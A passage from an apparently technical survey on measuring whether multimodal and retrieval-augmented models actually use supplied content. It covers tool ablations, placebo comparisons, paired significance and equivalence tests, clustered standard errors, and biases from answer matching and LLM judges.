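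Comparing the model's answers just before and just after a tool call is simpler, but it can't separate the effect of the crop's content from the effect of making the call. It is still a good way to find calls that turn right answers into wrong ones. In *ToolGate* (2026), the model had the right answer before the call in 309 cases where the tool then returned wrong output, and it switched to a wrong answer in 43 of them (13.9%).

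Low dependence on the crop may also reflect the benchmark. Qwen2.5-VL, CodeV's starting model, scores 75.0% on V\* without any tool. *VisualNeedle* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents 300 questions about details that nearly always cover 1% of the picture or less. On these questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 16.3% without tools, 56.0% with real crops and 12.0% when every crop came back black, so the content effect is 44.0 points. On V\*, the same model scored 97.4% with real crops and 84.3% with black ones. The model can clearly use crops, but most V\* questions don't require it to.

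### Removing image search from an agent

Search tools can bring in new facts, so they are closer to the retrieval systems in knowledge-based VQA. Ma, Liu and colleagues, whose benchmark ties its questions to a fixed copy of Wikipedia, also tested an agent on the open web. The agent runs on Qwen3.6-27B and can crop the picture, search for text, read web pages, search for images by description, and run reverse image searches.

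The benchmark has three kinds of question. The first asks how the subject looks in a different photograph. The second describes a person or thing in the picture and asks for a fact about it. The third gives a fact and asks which person or thing in the picture it fits. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for each kind.

| Run | Look in another photograph | Find a fact | Match a fact to the picture |
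|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 53.2 | 41.8 | 44.6 |
| All five tools | 62.2 | 50.7 | 51.5 |
| Without image search | 30.8 | 51.3 | 50.1 |
| Without reverse image search | 56.4 | 43.8 | 45.7 |
| No tools, names supplied | 53.8 | 76.5 | 84.6 |
| Gold evidence | 81.6 | 89.6 | 89.0 |

Removing image search lowered the agent's score by 31.4 points on questions about another photograph, which Ma, Liu and colleagues take as confirmation that these questions rely heavily on outside images. But the same model scored 53.2% with no tools, only 9.0 points below the complete agent. The other 22.4 points of the drop arose because the agent did worse with an incomplete set of tools than with none. It may have searched for text, found nothing about the photograph and then failed to fall back on the answer it would have given without tools. Instructing it to answer from its own knowledge when a search fails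 would test this explanation.

Supplying the subject's name helps show what the search needs to provide. For questions about another photograph, the name added only 0.6 points, while gold evidence added 28.4. Knowing who is in the picture doesn't reveal what they wore on another occasion, so outside images do help answer these questions. However, the agent gained less from finding them than the drop of 31.4 points suggests.

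For the other two kinds of question, giving the model the subject's name added 34.7 and 40.0 points. The agent with all five tools gained only 8.9 and 6.9 points, and it lost most of that gain without reverse image search, the tool best suited to identifying the subject. The model already knew many of the facts but needed the name to recall them, and the agent's searches often failed to find it.

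How often the agent called a tool was a poor guide to how much that tool improved its accuracy. Image search made up 14.2% of the agent's calls on questions that require matching a fact to the picture, but removing it lowered accuracy on those questions by only 1.4 points.

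## Deciding whether a difference is real

A change of 1.4 points, like the agent's loss without image search, may be a small real effect or an accident of which questions the benchmark included. A different training run or random placebo could also have changed the figure. Statistical tests show how large a difference chance could plausibly produce, but they don't explain why a score changed.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a model answers 1,000 questions with the real source and the same 1,000 with a placebo.

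| | Right with the placebo | Wrong with the placebo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right with the real source | 480 | 60 | 540 |
| Wrong with the real source | 45 | 415 | 460 |
| Total | 525 | 475 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is 54.0% with the real source and 52.5% with the placebo, so the content effect is 1.5 points.

### Comparing the runs question by question

The 895 questions on which the two runs agree can't show which condition is better. McNemar's test therefore uses only the 105 discordant questions, those that the model got right in one run and wrong in the other. If the content made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to go either way. With b = 60 and c = 45, the test statistic is

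(b − c)² / (b + c) = 15² / 105 = 2.14

This gives a p-value of about 0.14, the probability of a split at least this uneven if the content had no effect. An exact calculation, which treats each discordant question as a coin toss, gives 0.17. Both are above 0.05, the usual threshold for significance.

A confidence interval is more informative because it shows which effects are compatible with the data. For n questions, the standard error of the content effect is

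SE = √[ (b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)² ] / √n

which is 1.02 points here. The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or −0.5 to 3.5 points. For scores with partial credit, such as the VQA Score, the standard error is the standard deviation of the per-question differences divided by √n.

A common mistake is to treat the two accuracies as independent, which would give a standard error of 2.23 points and an interval from −2.9 to 5.9. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) explains that this overstates the uncertainty because both runs use the same easy and hard questions. Ignoring the shared questions can greatly increase the p-value. When Kuehlkamp and colleagues compared real with shuffled headings on Wikipedia, their paired analysis gave a p-value of 0.017, while a secondary model that did not account for which scores belonged to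 the same question gave 0.49.

The standard error also determines how small an effect a test can reliably detect. A test at the 5% significance level will detect a true effect 80% of the time if the effect is about 2.8 standard errors, or 2.9 points in the example. Detecting a 1.5-point effect as reliably would take about 3,700 questions. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, warns against adapting sample-size calculators meant for independent groups. In one example, a tempting adjustment to the output of three standard tools gave 515 questions when the correct number was 1,028.

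### Questions that share an image or a subject

These formulas assume that the questions are independent, but often they are not. E-VQA pairs a question with up to five images, and other benchmarks ask several questions about one photograph. If the retriever finds the right article for a church, it may correct all five answers about that church, which is closer to one observation than to five.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a standard error for paired comparisons with such clusters. It is equivalent to

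SE = (1/n) · √[ Σ_c ( Σ_i (d_ic − d̄) )² ]

where d_ic is the score with the real source minus the score with the placebo on question i in cluster c, and d̄ is the average difference. The inner sum adds up the deviations within a cluster before squaring them, so deviations in the same direction increase the standard error and deviations in opposite directions cancel out.

If the 1,000 questions come from 200 photographs with five questions each, and the differences within a photograph have a correlation of 0.25, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.25 = 2. The wider interval runs from −1.3 to 4.3 points. In Miller's real examples of single scores on two reading tests with several questions per passage, clustering increased the standard error by about 10% on one test and tripled it on the other.

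In the robot experiment by Liu and colleagues, retrieval by image succeeded 14 percentage points more often than random retrieval, and McNemar's test on the 250 trials gave a p-value of 0.0004. But the trials covered only 25 tasks. Liu and colleagues allowed for this with a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the data. They drew whole tasks rather than single trials, and the resulting interval for the difference ran from −0.4 to 28.8 points. The McNemar result is good evidence of a difference on these 25 tasks, but the evidence that the difference would carry over to new tasks is weaker.

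Liu and colleagues also tested a method that searched with features from the robot's own model. It gained 14.4 points over random retrieval, with an interval of 2.8 to 26.0, and they conclude that it was the only method to show a reliable improvement. The direct difference between this method and retrieval by image was 0.4 points, with an interval from −10.4 to 10.8, so the results don't show that it is the better of the two.

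### Training runs and placebo draws

The intervals so far treat the model and the placebo as fixed. If the tester trains one model with the source and another with the placebo, each pair of training runs will give a slightly different content effect. Both models in a pair should start from the same weights and train on the questions in the same order.

Suppose five such pairs give effects of 1.5, 2.5, 0.0, 2.5 and 1.0 points. The mean is still 1.5, and its standard error across runs is 0.47. With only five pairs, the 95% interval needs a multiplier of 2.78 instead of 1.96, which gives 0.2 to 2.8 points. This interval excludes zero, but it describes new training runs tested on the same 1,000 questions. To cover new questions as well, the tester can roughly combine the two standard errors:

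√(1.02² + 0.47²) = 1.12

The interval is then −0.7 to 3.7. It is slightly too wide because chance variation in single answers is counted in both parts, but it is a better guide than an interval based on either part alone. A bootstrap that resamples both images and training runs avoids this approximation.

A single run can favour the wrong condition. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) repeated each of eight comparisons between two compression methods five times, changing only the random sample of text that both methods used to set the compression. In five of the eight comparisons, which method did better depended on the sample.

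Random placebos also need repeated draws. If scores range from 51.2% to 54.0% across ten draws of irrelevant articles, a tester who tried only the highest-scoring draw would report a content effect of zero. Redrawing at test time takes little compute, so averaging over ten or more draws is easy. When the placebo is part of training, using a new draw for each pair of runs makes the spread across pairs reflect variation from both the training runs and the placebo draws.

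### When a difference is not significant

The test in the example was too small to distinguish a 3-point gain from no gain, since the 95% interval includes both. Many developers would welcome a 3-point gain, so we can't conclude from the p-value of 0.17 that the content is useless.

To show that the content contributes little, the tester needs an equivalence test. The tester first sets a margin, the smallest effect that would matter. A developer who would not maintain a search service for less than 2 points could set the margin at 2. The standard method uses two one-sided tests (TOST), one to reject an effect of +2 points or more and the other to reject −2 or less. This amounts to checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −2 and +2. In the example, that interval is −0.2 to 3.2, so the result is not statistically significant and does not show equivalence either.

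Inconclusive results are common. Of the 1,707 comparisons Singh collected between a compressed model and its original, about 70% were neither significantly different nor equivalent at a margin of 2 points. Showing equivalence may take more questions than people expect. With discordant answers on 10.5% of questions and a true effect of zero, a test would need about 2,250 questions for an 80% chance of showing equivalence at a margin of 2 points, and about 9,000 at a margin of 1 point.

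The tester has to set the margin before seeing the results, because almost any difference counts as equivalence if the margin is wide enough. Singh's audit of published claims briefly used each paper's largest reported difference as that paper's margin, which raised the number of evaluations it judged too small from one to five. Singh later withdrew that reading because the margins came from measured results, not from a standard chosen in advance.

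A result can also be both significant and equivalent. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, found significant differences between the languages for four models, but none was larger than 4.8 points, well within the margin of 10. That margin would be much too wide for most content effects. Where no margin is obvious, the tester can report the narrowest one that the data support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does in a study of what models can report about their own computation. In the example, the narrowest margin is 3.2 points.

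### The tests on random cues

Shrestha and colleagues trained models with human, irrelevant and random cues, and used significance tests to support their claim that the cues' content did not matter. They drew 5,000 non-overlapping subsets of the test questions and averaged each subset's accuracy over five training runs. They then compared the models with Welch's t-test, which tests whether two averages differ. Comparisons of human cues with irrelevant or random cues all gave p-values of 0.3 or higher, while every comparison with the model trained without cues gave a p-value that rounded to 0.0.

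The p-values add little evidence. Welch's test treats the two sets of values as independent, although every version answered the same questions. Averaging over the five runs before testing also hides the variation between runs. P-values above 0.3 would not establish equivalence even in a paired test.

The size of the differences is much better evidence. Human cues differed from each placebo by at most 0.2 points, while the total gain was over 8. The test set has roughly 220,000 questions, and the versions disagreed on about a tenth of them, so a rough paired standard error is

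√(0.10 / 220,000) = 0.0007

or 0.07 points. A paired test might therefore have called a difference of 0.2 points significant, but it would still be tiny compared with the gain. Shared images and variation between training runs would make the true uncertainty larger. Still, the results strongly suggest that the cues' content explains very little of the gain on this test.

Shrestha and colleagues also report overlaps of about 90% between versions, meaning that both were right or both wrong on that share of questions. They take this as a sign that the versions do not work in fundamentally different ways. But HINT with human cues also had an 83.6% overlap with the model trained without cues, despite the 8-point gap between them. An overlap of 90% is hard to interpret without knowing how often two training runs of the same version agree.

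HINT's placebo versions agreed with each other more often than with the human-cue version, so the human cues probably changed some answers. SCR did not show this pattern. Its irrelevant-cue and random-cue versions agreed with each other no more often than its human-cue and irrelevant-cue versions did.

Equal accuracy does not show equal behaviour either, because gains and harms can cancel out. If 50 of 1,000 answers change from wrong to right and another 50 from right to wrong, accuracy stays the same but a tenth of the results change. In Singh's collection, the models got different questions right in 128 of the 145 comparisons with exactly equal accuracies. The median disagreement across the 145 was 7.2%. Some disagreement is unavoidable. When Kübler and colleagues repeated an identical run at temperature 0, 1.3% of the scores changed, which they attribute to rounding in the computation.

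### Several comparisons at once

A study with four benchmarks or four placebos has several chances of a false alarm. If none of the effects is real and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one of four falls below 0.05 is about 19%. Holm's correction keeps this chance at 5% or less:

1. Put the p-values in order, from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/4, the next with 0.05/3, then 0.05/2 and 0.05.
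3. Stop at the first one that is above its threshold, and treat it and all larger ones as not significant.

With p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.030 and 0.200, the first two pass after correction and the other two fail, although 0.030 is below 0.05. A tester who will claim success only if the real source beats every placebo doesn't need the correction, because one failed comparison rules out the claim.

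A correction for multiple comparisons works only if it covers every comparison that could have been reported as the main result. Kuehlkamp and colleagues had eleven conditions and several measures, so they chose four contrasts on one measure in advance and labelled everything else exploratory. For a test of knowledge use, the content effect on questions that need the source is a sensible main contrast.

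A significant gain in one condition and a nonsignificant gain in another do not show that the two conditions differ. Suppose the model in the running example scores 51.0% with no source. The real source adds 3.0 points (p ≈ 0.005 if 68 answers improve and 38 get worse), and the placebo adds 1.5 points (p = 0.17). The direct comparison between the real source and the placebo is not significant, so these results do not establish that the source's content helps.

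### Errors in scoring

Adding more questions will not correct a scoring rule that favours one condition. Benchmarks often take their reference answers from the same articles that the system retrieves, so a model that copies a phrase will match the reference exactly. A model answering from memory may write "the US" where the reference has "United States". Suppose 60% of answers are correct both with and without retrieval, and strict matching accepts 95% of the correct answers copied from the source but only 85% of those from memory. The scores would be 57% and 51%, a difference of 6 points even though accuracy is the same.

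*GainRAG* (2025) notes that longer answers tend to do better under lenient matching, which accepts any output containing the reference answer, and worse on F1, which penalises extra words. The choice of metric can therefore affect a placebo test. In *Evaluating Compressed Memory* (2026), Oh, Jwa and colleagues gave a text-only model passages compressed into a single vector. F1 was 19.4 with no passage, 24.8 with a passage from another question and 29.9 with the retrieved passage. But it was uncertain whether the wrong passage changed how often the output contained an accepted answer, so it may have raised F1 mostly by making the answers shorter.

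An automatic judge, a language model that grades answers, recognises paraphrases but makes other errors. If θ is the true accuracy, the share of answers it marks correct is

p = θ · q₁ + (1 − θ) · (1 − q₀)

where q₁ is the share of right answers it accepts and q₀ the share of wrong answers it rejects. If these rates are the same in both conditions, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by q₁ + q₀ − 1. With q₁ = 0.95 and q₀ = 0.90, the effect of 1.5 points would shrink to 1.3. But a wrong answer that quotes an article may look more convincing. If the judge rejects only 85% of wrong answers in the run with the real source, the measured effect grows to 3.6 points.

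Error rates do differ between the systems being compared. In one test by Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, the value of q₁ + q₀ − 1 for biology questions was 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on another's. Fiedler also found a case in which correcting two models' scores with shared error rates gave a confidently negative difference when the true one was positive. The safest remedy is to have people grade a sample of answers from each condition without knowing which condition they came from. The tester can then estimate separate error rates and correct each score with

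θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends confidence intervals that also reflect the limited size of the graded sample.

When the answer is already in the input, even perfect scoring can't show whether the model copied it or reasoned its way to it. *The Copy Ceiling* (2026) compares the share of correct names in a model's answers with the share already present in its context. A difference of zero doesn't rule out good reasoning, since the model may have had to work out which name was right. Testers can add a copying baseline, such as a rule that always gives the first year in the article. If the baseline scores as well as the model, accuracy alone is weak evidence that the model connected the year with the church's construction.

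### Reading the conditions together

The table gives invented accuracies in percent for several patterns of results. For questions the model answers correctly without a source, the "follows edit" column gives the share of answers in the altered condition that match the changed fact. In every row but the last, differences of one or two points pass an equivalence test and larger ones are statistically significant.

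| Off | Placebo | Real source | Follows edit | Gold | What the pattern supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 55 | 80 | 70 | The model uses the content, and better retrieval could help further |
| 40 | 55 | 55 | 10 | 56 | The gain comes from a side effect, such as longer input or a change in training |
| 40 | 30 | 41 | 75 | 65 | The content helps, but harm from the added text cancels the gain |
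| 40 | 40 | 41 | 75 | 70 | The model can use good evidence, but the retriever rarely finds it |
| 40 | 40 | 41 | 10 | 41 | There is no sign of use even with the right evidence; the labels also need checking |
| 40 | 40 | 55 | 15 | 70 | The content helps, but the model may use it only to identify the subject, or may reject false facts |
| 85 | 85 | 86 | 80 | 87 | The model follows the source but rarely needs it for these questions |
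| 85 | 85 | 86 | 5 | 87 | The model answers without the source; whether it reads and rejects the edits is unclear |
| 51 | 52.5 | 54 | Any | Any | The content effect is unresolved with 1,000 questions |
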